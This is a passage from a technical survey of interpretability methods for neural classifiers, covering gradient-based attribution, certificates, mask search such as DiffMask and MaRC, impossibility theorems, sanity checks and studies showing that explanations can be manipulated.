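In these examples, a short explanation captures part of the output, but for some functions it captures nothing. Suppose each of ten features is either +1 or −1 and the model outputs their product. This is the parity function, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Someone who knows nine of the features still cannot tell whether the output is +1 or −1, because the tenth can flip it.

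Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give a definition that makes this exact. A set $C$ of features is a certificate with error $\varepsilon$ for the input $x$ if

$$\Pr_{y}\big[f(y) \neq f(x) \;\big|\; y_C = x_C\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is a random input that agrees with $x$ on the features in $C$. In other words, fixing those features nearly settles the prediction, whatever the others are. For parity, the probability is exactly one half for every set that leaves out even one feature. The only certificate that beats a coin flip is the whole input.

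Gradient scores give no warning of this. Take the input where all ten features are +1, and use zeros as the baseline. Integrated gradients gives each feature a score of

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^9\, d\alpha = 0.1$$

which is the same row of scores as for the ten words that simply add up. In the additive model, keeping three features and setting the rest to the baseline gives an output of 0.3. In the parity model it gives 0, because one zero is enough to make the product zero. A user who sees only the scores can't tell which of these models produced them.

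A different rule doesn't help either if it still gives one number per feature. Consider $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. To predict all three effects, the scores would have to satisfy $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 1$ and $a_1 + a_2 = 1$, which is impossible, and the three absolute errors always add up to at least 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives the smallest possible total error for products of any number of features and conjectures that it grows exponentially with that number. A single product avoids this growth if the test adds features to an empty input instead of removing them, but the error for a sum of two overlapping products seems to grow in the same way even then.

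Real text classifiers are probably much closer to the additive model than to parity. Allowing a small error can also make a certificate much shorter. Blanc and colleagues point out that a model can have a one-feature certificate with 1% error even though its only error-free certificate contains every feature.

One such model takes eleven binary features and outputs the first, except on the ten inputs that match $x$ on the first feature and differ from it on exactly one of the others. With the first feature fixed at its value in $x$, the other ten can take 1,024 combinations, of which ten give the wrong answer, an error of just under 1%. But we must fix all eleven features to rule out all ten exceptions. Requiring perfect sufficiency can therefore lengthen an explanation from one word to the entire text.

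### Trimming and smoothing

The easiest way to impose a form is to edit the scores. Keeping the $k$ largest scores and setting the others to zero always gives at most $k$ features, and keeping the best window of $k$ words always gives a connected phrase. But the edited scores no longer satisfy completeness. In the six-word example, the top three add up to 0.85 instead of 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would credit word 1 with 0.35, although it contributed 0.30.

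Smoothing can also give the highest score to a word that contributed little. Suppose we replace each score in the six-word example with the average of itself and its neighbours. Word 5, which contributed only 0.05, then gets (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25)/3 = 0.20, the highest score in the row, because it stands between two important words.

When Gong and colleagues made the gradient map for one image sparse, its fidelity score fell by more than 82%. They measured fidelity by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording how far the class score dropped. They chose the image to motivate their own method, so the result shows that the loss can be large, but not how large it usually is. The loss should also depend on the test. A plain cut-off keeps the surviving pixels in their original order, so a test that deleted only those pixels would show no loss.

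Methods like SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, build the smoothing into the rule. For a finished model, the result is the exact gradient of a different function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a blurred version of the model. For example, $f = \max(0, x)$ has slope 0 below zero and 1 above it. With noise of standard deviation 1, the blurred slope is 0.46 at $x = -0.1$ and 0.54 at $x = 0.1$. The model ignores the feature at the first point and uses it fully at the second, but the smoothed scores make the model appear to half-use it at both.

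Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the blurred model a surrogate and define the explanation gap as the squared difference between its gradient and the original's, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\big\|^2\,dx$$

Most methods have only an implicit surrogate, so the team measured a stand-in. They decomposed each map into coarse and fine spatial patterns and computed its average frequency, which is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones. A method's gap is the difference between its average frequency and that of the plain gradient.

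They compared two versions of an image classifier trained on Imagenette, the ten-class photograph set. One used ReLU, the common activation function $\max(0,x)$ with its sharp kink. The other used a rounded version, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$ with $\beta = 0.9$. Some of the results (multiplied by 10,000, and meaningful only relative to each other) are:

| | ReLU: complexity | ReLU: gap | Rounded: complexity | Rounded: gap |
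|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. On the ReLU network, the methods with smoother maps had the largest gaps. Training with the rounded function worked better than smoothing the explanation. It roughly halved the complexity of the plain gradient map and left no gap, since the map is still the network's own gradient.

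For images, where neighbouring pixels are similar, Mehrpanah and colleagues also link the fine grain of a raw gradient map to sharp changes in the network's function. This lends some support to the possibility, raised by Smilkov and colleagues, that much of the apparent noise reflects the network's real behaviour.

The gap is a fairly lenient measure, though, because it compares only how fine-grained two maps are, not which pixels they highlight. Moving all the highlighted pixels from a dog to the grass beside it would leave the gap at zero. The plain gradient also has a gap of zero by definition, so a small gap means fidelity to the gradient, which measures only local sensitivity. Because training stopped at a preset accuracy for each dataset, the comparison doesn't show whether the rounded function would reduce accuracy in a fully trained network.

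### Searching for a mask

The strongest objection to the fixed-scores argument is that a post-hoc method can search directly, without gradient scores, for a short piece of the input on which the trained model makes the same prediction as on the full input.

A short, connected phrase is easy to select after training. A 145-word beer review contains only 131 windows of 15 words, so the user can run the classifier on each one with everything else blanked out and keep the window whose output is closest to the original. That window meets the limits on length and connectedness exactly, and no other 15-word window comes closer to the original output. The search takes fewer passes than integrated gradients with 300 steps. Selecting scattered words is much harder, because there are about $10^{20}$ ways to choose 15 of them.

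Four published methods handle harder versions of the problem:

| Method | Length | Connection | Replacement for hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMask | As short as a margin of error allows | None | One learned vector |
| Greedy rationalization | Stops when the prediction returns | None | Left out of the input |
| MaRC | Penalty | Encouraged | Padding tokens |
| SSplain | Hard limit | Penalty | Black pixels |

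**DiffMask.** De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, train a small network to predict which tokens the model can do without. If $z$ is the mask and $\hat{x}$ the masked input, the objective is

$$\min \sum_x \|z(x)\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big] \le m$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ counts the tokens kept, and $D$ measures how much the model's output changes. The objective fixes the permitted change and minimizes length, the reverse of HardKuma. Training again uses a Lagrange multiplier, so the change may exceed the margin $m$ on an individual text.

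On film-review sentences, DiffMask hid 46.3% of the tokens, and the F1 score of the model it was explaining rose from 37.9% to 38.3%. But on sentences of up to 25 words, where an exact search was possible, a version that fitted a separate mask to each sentence found the shortest sufficient mask only 33% of the time. The REINFORCE alternative found it 9% of the time.

De Cao and colleagues also argue that the shortest mask can be a bad explanation. They trained a model to decide whether a sequence of digits contained more 8s than 1s, and it was over 99% accurate. Exact search explained each decision with a single digit. One 8 with no 1s is enough to produce the answer "more 8s", but the model must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right so often. In a question-answering example, the search dropped even the question and kept essentially just the answer, "Stanford University", which the model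 still predicted because it had little else to choose from.

A search that already has the model's answer can drop words that the model needed to reach it, a problem called hindsight bias. DiffMask reduces this bias by predicting the mask from the model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes at each layer). It can remove a token only if the states up to some layer already indicate that the token is unnecessary. In the counting task, DiffMask kept all the 8s and 1s once the model had processed the question. The better explanation was therefore the longer one, which counts against treating shortness as a sign of quality.

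**Greedy rationalization.** Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, explain one generated word at a time. For a word $y_t$, they want the smallest set $S$ of earlier words from which the model would still predict it:

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{y'}\, p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t$$

An exact search is too slow in general, so the algorithm starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the word that most increases the probability of $y_t$. Suppose the next word is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" raises the probability to 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry" and 0.04 for "The", so "loud" joins the set. The search stops once "bark" is the most likely word. If no small set works, the search continues until it includes the entire context, so the final set is always sufficient but not always short.

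In a test on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, each prompt contained an irrelevant sentence and a clue, such as a country whose capital the model had to name. For comparison, the team ranked words by gradients or attention and added them in that order until the model made the right prediction.

| Order of adding words | Average length | Free of words from the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 43% |
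| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
| Gradient length | 22.5 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% |
| Gradient times input | 38.0 | 1% |

Greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times the shortest possible length in the 40 cases where the team searched exhaustively. The gradient rankings almost always included the clue, but restoring the prediction took three to five times as many words, since high-scoring words don't necessarily form a sufficient set. More than half of the greedy rationales still included at least one irrelevant word.

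On human-annotated story passages, greedy rationales averaged 17.9 words, against 48.7 for the best alternative, and matched the annotations better (F1 of 0.35 against 0.28). Part of that advantage came from the greedy method stopping sooner. After the first five words, the attention ranking matched the annotations better than the greedy ranking.

**MaRC.** Unlike these methods, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, try to select neighbouring words, because a word like "good" means something different after "not". They add that the context matters even without a "not", because a reader has to see that the word is absent.

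Their method, MaRC, uses gradients to optimize the mask for each text separately. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the text with everything outside the rationale faded out, and $\bar{x}$ the text with the rationale itself faded out. For class $c$, the objective in one version is

$$\min\; -\log p(c \mid \tilde x) + \log p(c \mid \bar x) + \alpha_\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i\Big)^2 - \frac{\alpha_\sigma}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

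The first term rewards sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. The third keeps the mask values $\lambda_i$ small. The fourth favors connected phrases through a parameter $\sigma_i$ that controls how far each word influences its neighbours. Every word has a weight $w_i$, and the mask value at word $j$ is

$$\lambda_j = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A word with weight 3 and $\sigma_i = 4$ adds 2.3 to the total of the next word and 1.1 to the one after that. With $\sigma_i = 0.25$, it adds only 0.05 to the next word, so it can be selected alone. The objective rewards large values of $\sigma_i$ but doesn't require them.

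The test used a standard classifier of movie reviews. One measure counted a human-marked passage as found if its overlap with the method's passage was more than half of the text the two covered together. MaRC had the highest F1 score on this measure, at 0.163, compared with 0.125 for occlusion and 0.036 to 0.084 for the gradient methods. All of these scores are low, so even MaRC was weak at finding the passages people mark.

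The most useful result comes from leaving out the reward for connection:

| | Passages found (F1) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MaRC | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| No reward for connection | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |

The reward nearly doubled the agreement on passages and reduced comprehensiveness very little. Evidence in a movie review seems to come in phrases, so the loss from contiguity was much smaller here than in the six-word example. MaRC's other drawbacks are that it takes two to three minutes per text and gives words fractional scores. A separate regression model sets the percentage of words to show, so the displayed length doesn't come from the objective.

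**SSplain.** Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *SSplain*, add a hard limit. They explain a classifier that looks for an eye disease of premature infants in images of the retina's blood vessels. For an image $X$ with label $y$, they choose a mask $M$ by solving

$$\min_M\; \ell\big(f(X \odot M),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\nu(M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|M\|_0 \le k,\;\; 0 \le M_{ij} \le 1$$

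The loss $\ell$ is low if the classifier labels the masked image correctly. The penalty $\nu$ adds up the differences between neighboring mask values, which favors connected regions. At most $k$ pixels in the mask may be nonzero.

The algorithm alternates between improving the mask by gradient descent and projecting a copy of it onto the constraint. The projection keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4) becomes (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0). Each round pulls the mask towards its copy until, ideally, the two agree.

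The published algorithm returns the mask after a fixed number of rounds (50 in the experiments), but only the copy is guaranteed to meet the limit. If the two haven't converged, the returned mask can exceed it. Returning the copy would fix this, although predictions made from it might be slightly worse. The limit was also loose, at half of the nonzero pixels.

On 100 retinal images, SSplain's top-ranked pixels restored the classifier's accuracy faster than those of nine other methods and formed larger connected pieces of vessel. Removing those pixels also reduced accuracy more. But on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, occlusion and gradient times input did better than SSplain when the test removed pixels. In the main experiments, Sunger and colleagues gave SSplain's search the correct label instead of the classifier's prediction, so when the classifier was wrong, the mask highlighted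 evidence for a diagnosis that the classifier hadn't made.

### Whether the search will find anything

Making a mask short and connected after training doesn't guarantee that it is sufficient. For parity, no short, connected mask is. A window search would still return its best three features, but accuracy using only those features would be no better than chance.

Even when a small certificate exists, finding it can be hard. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to a ten-word text if word 1 is present or if words 2 to 10 are all present. Word 1 is sufficient alone. But a search that starts with the full text and deletes word 1 first can't delete any other word without losing the "yes", so it stops at nine words.

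*Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) states that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably find an error-free certificate whose size is bounded by any fixed function of the smallest one's size. Even checking that a proposed certificate has no exceptions is coNP-complete, so it has no efficient algorithm under the same assumption either.

Blanc and colleagues avoid these worst-case results by allowing their algorithm a small error and letting it fail on a small fraction of inputs. The algorithm runs efficiently, and the size of its certificates depends on the model's average certificate size, not directly on the total number of features. For parity, the average certificate is the whole input, so the guarantee doesn't help with models like this, which have no short explanations. The proof also assumes that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which is far from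 true of words in a sentence.

The four mask-search methods avoid the hardness of checking a certificate by using a weaker test. A certificate has to hold for most or all ways of filling in the hidden features, but these methods try only one replacement, such as padding or black pixels. "Gorgeous ruby red" might keep the prediction at 0.88 when the other words are blank, but it would probably fail if one of the hidden words were "not". Almost any phrase in a review would fail a test that allowed no errors, because some surrounding sentence could reverse its meaning.

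### Whether a masked input means anything

The single replacement may also be unlike anything the model has processed. For example, Vafa and colleagues found that when GPT-2 received only the word "the", placed anywhere but the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". A search that relies on such predictions may select words because they interact with this odd behaviour.

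Brinner and Zarrieß use padding tokens because their classifier encountered them throughout training. That is sensible, but padding normally comes after a text, not in the middle of a sentence, and the optimization also uses fractional mixtures of words and padding. They warn that optimizing a network's input tends to produce strange inputs that the network classifies with great confidence, and their method adds random noise and favors smooth masks partly to prevent this. SSplain uses black pixels, which are a more natural choice because most of a retinal image is already black, although real vessels rarely have holes in them.

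Guide Labs dealt with this problem by training Steerling-8B with masks from the start, but a short round of such training later can be enough. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts with randomly missing words. This mostly removed the repeated "the" and didn't hurt the model's predictions on complete texts.

But fine-tuning produces a new model, so the rationales explain the new model, not the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites evidence that models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input, so equal performance doesn't make the two interchangeable. Someone investigating a decision the original model already made would need to check that the fine-tuned model reached it in a similar way.

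### Showing a part and depending on it

Even a perfect search for a short, connected phrase does not restrict which words the classifier uses. Suppose the beer classifier gives the full six-word review 0.90, and the search finds that "gorgeous ruby red" alone gives 0.88. The classifier still computed the 0.90 from all six words. If the reviewer changes "faint" to "heavenly", the classifier's output may rise to 0.94, even if the search selects the same three words again.

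A rationale model does restrict its predictor, which receives only the phrase. If $m(x)$ is the mask, the difference is between

$$f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f\big(m(x) \odot x\big)$$

A post-hoc method computes the first and shows $m(x)$ beside it. A rationale model's prediction is the second.

The user of a post-hoc search could turn the search into a selector by discarding the 0.90 and adopting the 0.88 as the official prediction. The old classifier would then be the predictor, and the selector would still read everything, as selectors usually do. DiffMask's results on film reviews suggest that this need not reduce accuracy much. FRESH, Jain and colleagues' method, goes further by training a new predictor on the extracted text. In both cases, the explanation is for a different system from the one the user started with.

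In the parity example, a rationale model that may use only three of the ten features can do no better than guess, and its developers will notice the poor accuracy as soon as they test it. A post-hoc method with the same limit leaves the original model's accuracy at 100% and displays three features beside each correct answer. Users can't tell from the display that those features carry no information about the prediction unless they run the model on them alone.

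## What a gradient score tells about the model's behaviour

A gradient score can be correctly computed and still not support predictions about inputs the model hasn't processed. For example, a high score for "gorgeous" doesn't necessarily mean that stronger praise would raise the rating further, or that the rating would drop without the word.

A feature can get the same score in two models that respond differently to a small change in it. The one-feature models $f(t) = t$ and $g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$ both output 0 at the baseline $t = 0$ and 1 at the input $t = 1$. Integrated gradients therefore gives the feature a score of 1 in each model, as must every complete method, because the only feature has to account for the whole change in output. But the slope at $t = 1$ is 1 for $f$ and $3 - 4 = -1$ for $g$, which peaks at $t = 0.75$ and then declines. If $t$ were an applicant's income and the output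 the chance of getting a loan, a slightly higher income would raise that chance under $f$ and lower it under $g$.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem holds generally for methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear here if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, have both properties.

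The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has at least some weight outside the range of values the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever the behaviour inside that range, the class includes models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

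Now pick any two behaviours within the range, such as "rises" and "falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the scores. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of answering "falls" among all falling models, and specificity its lowest chance of answering "rises" among all rising ones. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip, which ignores the scores, already achieves a total of 1.

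The proof constructs models that behave as required near the input and have any chosen score. Suppose the model should fall between $t = 0.8$ and $t = 1.2$, with $f(t) = 2 - t$ in that range. Its output at the input $t = 1$ is 1. To give the feature a score of 5, we set the output at the baseline $t = 0$ to −4 and draw a straight line from there to 1.2 at $t = 0.8$. A model that rises as $f(t) = t$ within the same range can also start from −4 and get a score of 5. A rule that uses only the scores must therefore output "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$. The argument extends to many features if we use models that ignore all but one of them.

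Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. One is recourse, which means telling people how to change a feature to get a better decision. The other is checking whether a model depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They also cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem implies that a score near zero doesn't establish this.

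However, this is a worst-case result. The rule must work for every model in the class, and training may rarely produce models like the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also computed an average over a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time.

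That result needs an unstated condition, such as a baseline that averages zero. For $n = 2$ and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, each used half the time, the signs disagree for 31% of models. But a single baseline of 0.8 also meets the stated condition, and with it the signs disagree for only 2%. When the baseline is close to the input, the score mostly reflects the model's behaviour near the input.

### How trained networks did

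Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (including credit approvals and chess outcomes) and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. Then they checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output and whether they predicted if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

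SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Zeros were generally a worse baseline than each feature's minimum value. On several of the tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better than guessing. On images, every method was near chance.

The image result is weaker evidence than it seems because each pixel counted as a feature, and one pixel has so little influence on a classifier that even its true effect is hard to measure. When the changes to a pixel were smaller, rounding sometimes left the output exactly the same. The results for tabular data are more informative because each column can matter by itself. None of the datasets was text.

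### Asking the model directly

The remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least 0.01 anywhere as a feature rises by up to 0.05, and suppose the model's slope never exceeds 1. A bump of height 0.01 must then be at least 0.02 wide, because the output needs room to rise and fall. That is 40% of the range, so each randomly chosen value has at least a 40% chance of landing on the bump. Five runs find it with probability $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$. (A bump cut off by the edge of the range can be half as wide, and then it takes eleven runs to exceed 90%.)

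This takes a lot of computation when features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, and the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features. The calculation also requires a limit on the model's slope, which is hard to establish for a large network. But many practical questions are much narrower. For example, a user can find out what the beer classifier would predict without "gorgeous" by blanking out the word and running the classifier once more.

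### Adding the same amount to every class score

Even the plain gradient, which was right about $f$ and $g$, depends on which output the user differentiates. With two classes, the logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ give the first class a probability of

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

so only the difference between the logits matters. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the gradient of each logit arbitrarily.

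For example, add $5x_2$ to both logits of a model that uses only $x_1$:

| | Original model | After adding $5x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | $z_1 = 2x_1$, $z_2 = 0$ | $z_1 = 2x_1 + 5x_2$, $z_2 = 5x_2$ |
| Gradient of $z_1$ | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of $z_1 - z_2$ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of $p_1$ at $x_1 = 0$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

After the change, $x_2$ has the largest logit gradient but doesn't affect any prediction. Integrated gradients has the same problem if it explains $z_1$. For a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), its scores are (2, 0) before the change and (2, 5) after it, and both pairs satisfy completeness. Removing a feature and measuring the drop in one logit also has this problem. This matters for language models because Grad-ELLM and Steerling-8B both score tokens by their effect on a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests measure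 probabilities or accuracy instead.

The natural reply is to explain a probability or a difference between logits, since the added function then cancels, as the last two rows of the table show. The difference is often the better choice. When $p_1$ is 0.999, its gradient is only 0.001 times that of $z_1 - z_2$, so small irregularities in the model can obscure it. With more than two classes, using a difference means naming the alternative, as in "why a beagle and not a terrier?", which also makes the question clearer.

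This reply doesn't cover every change that barely affects predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, fast wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Integrated gradients is much more stable here. For a single feature, completeness limits the change in its score to 0.002, because the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 at each end of the path.

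Real networks often have sensible-looking gradients, even though gradients can be this arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because logits also carry information about what images of each class look like, and gradients reflect it. They trained some CIFAR-100 classifiers to strengthen this information and others to have small gradients. Both kinds had clearer gradient maps than an ordinary network, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% for the first kind and 76.6% for the second. Their maps were also better than the ordinary network's gradients at identifying pixels that the ordinary network could do without. So a gradient map can do well in a deletion test partly because it marks typical features of the class, which reveal little about how a particular model tells classes apart.

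### Randomizing the weights

A more basic requirement is that the scores depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this in two ways. The first test replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The second compared maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which forced those networks to memorize the training images. A map that explains what a network learned should change a lot in both tests.

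Plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

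The outline remains because both methods multiply gradients by the input (or by its distance from the baseline). For example, suppose four pixels have values (0, 0, 5, 5) and the baseline is black. Gradients of (0.3, −1, 0.8, −0.6) give products of (0, 0, 4, −3), and the unrelated gradients (−0.7, 0.2, −0.5, 0.9) give (0, 0, −2.5, 4.5). Both maps highlight the last two pixels. A viewer who ignores the signs will recognize the object in either map and may conclude that the network found it.

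Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. If the image contains only a digit, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the digit, and for the trained network that is correct. They instead paired two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed the check, because its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained one. They conclude that the check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

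Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) go further in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointing out that a map of pure random noise does extremely well on the check because two noise maps have nothing in common. Plain gradients also benefit from being noisy. Randomizing only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no network built on them can, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score before and after randomization. In their own test, which replaced parts of the image with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking from the randomization check.

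Recent repetitions of the weight-randomization test mostly show that gradients depend on the weights. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), plain gradients were among the methods whose maps changed most after full randomization, on both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, but the paper adds that this sensitivity doesn't make them faithful. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces an image model with a built-in explanation map, integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the maps before and after randomization.

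Whether the built-in map fails depends on the measure. Its cosine similarity of 0.963 suggests a clear failure, but only 10.9% of its top-scoring patches stayed the same, about what chance would give. Smooth, positive maps can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

Sarpong and Commey describe these checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right if the check uses a suitable task and measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further and takes low similarity after randomization to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although random noise would pass the same test.

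### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

A score can depend on the weights and still be easy to manipulate. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly, searching for changes that would alter the map of scores but keep the predicted label. They changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps, which is hard to notice. In one example, the highest scores moved from a truck to a cloud above it.

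Even random changes of that size replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT alike, though the overall shape of the map usually survived. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack deliberately.

The cause is curvature combined with a large number of features. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and moving any one of them by a full unit changes the slope at a given pixel by 0.001. Moving all of them by 0.01 in the worst direction then changes that slope by $10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.1$, which may be as large as the slope itself. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, 2019) also trace the problem to the network's geometry and derive a limit on how much an explanation can change. They could make the map look like almost anything, including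 a written message that the explanation had been manipulated, while keeping the output about the same.

An attacker who controls the model doesn't need to alter the inputs. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small second network to give nearly equal outputs for every class but to have very large gradients at the first word of the text. They merged it with a normal text classifier by adding the outputs. On film-review sentences, the merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. The table gives the share of sentences in which the first word had the highest score:

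| | Original | Merged | Merged, with the original's gradients reduced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Wang and colleagues used gradients of the loss, so adding a common function to the logits can't explain this result. The result is closer to the fast wave, where the output hardly changes but its slope does. Averaging along a path protected integrated gradients well until the team also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients. Even then, the share for integrated gradients rose only from 0.3% to 5.6% on a task that compares two sentences.

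The most worrying test was on a classifier that used gender to tell surgeons from physicians in short biographies. Its gradient scores for words like "he" and "her" were 15% above the average word's score. In the merged model they were 56% below it, so someone auditing the model with gradients could easily have missed the bias. The integrated-gradients scores for these words stayed well above average. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible, and note that misleading gradients don't affect methods that only query the model.

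Integrated gradients can still be manipulated, though. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that a developer can keep a model's outputs the same on all realistic data while freely choosing its slopes in directions that lead away from that data. For example, if two features are always equal in practice, the models $x_1$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ give identical predictions, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (11, −10). Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the same two pairs of scores. Changing $x_2$ alone and running the models would also give very different results. Those results are correct, but they concern inputs that never occur.

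### Which questions a gradient answers

These failures come from using a score to measure something its formula doesn't compute, not from errors in the formulas. Integrated gradients scores $g$ at 1 because the output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, and the gradient of a shifted logit is the slope of that logit. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that each map of their altered photographs correctly measures the network's sensitivity at that image, and that the large difference between the maps comes from the network. Guided backpropagation is different because it changes the gradient, so its scores don't measure the model's slope.

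For small changes to one feature, the plain gradient is the right tool. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can identify sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, where complete and linear methods still can't be relied on. How small the change has to be depends on the model's curvature. If the slope changes at a rate of at most $M$, then the gradient's prediction for a step of size $h$ is off by at most $\frac{1}{2}Mh^2$. For $g$, $M$ is 4, so the error is $2h^2$:

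| Change in $t$ from 1 | Gradient's prediction | Actual change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.12 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.08 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

The gradient is nearly right for the small steps but has the wrong sign for the step back to the baseline. Integrated gradients, with a score of 1, is right for the step back to the baseline but wrong for the small steps. With several features, integrated gradients can be wrong even about moving one of them to the baseline, as it was for $x_1x_2$.

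Gradients are also the natural choice for finding which small change to an input would affect the output most, as adversarial training does at every step. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its gradient also gives the effect of large changes.

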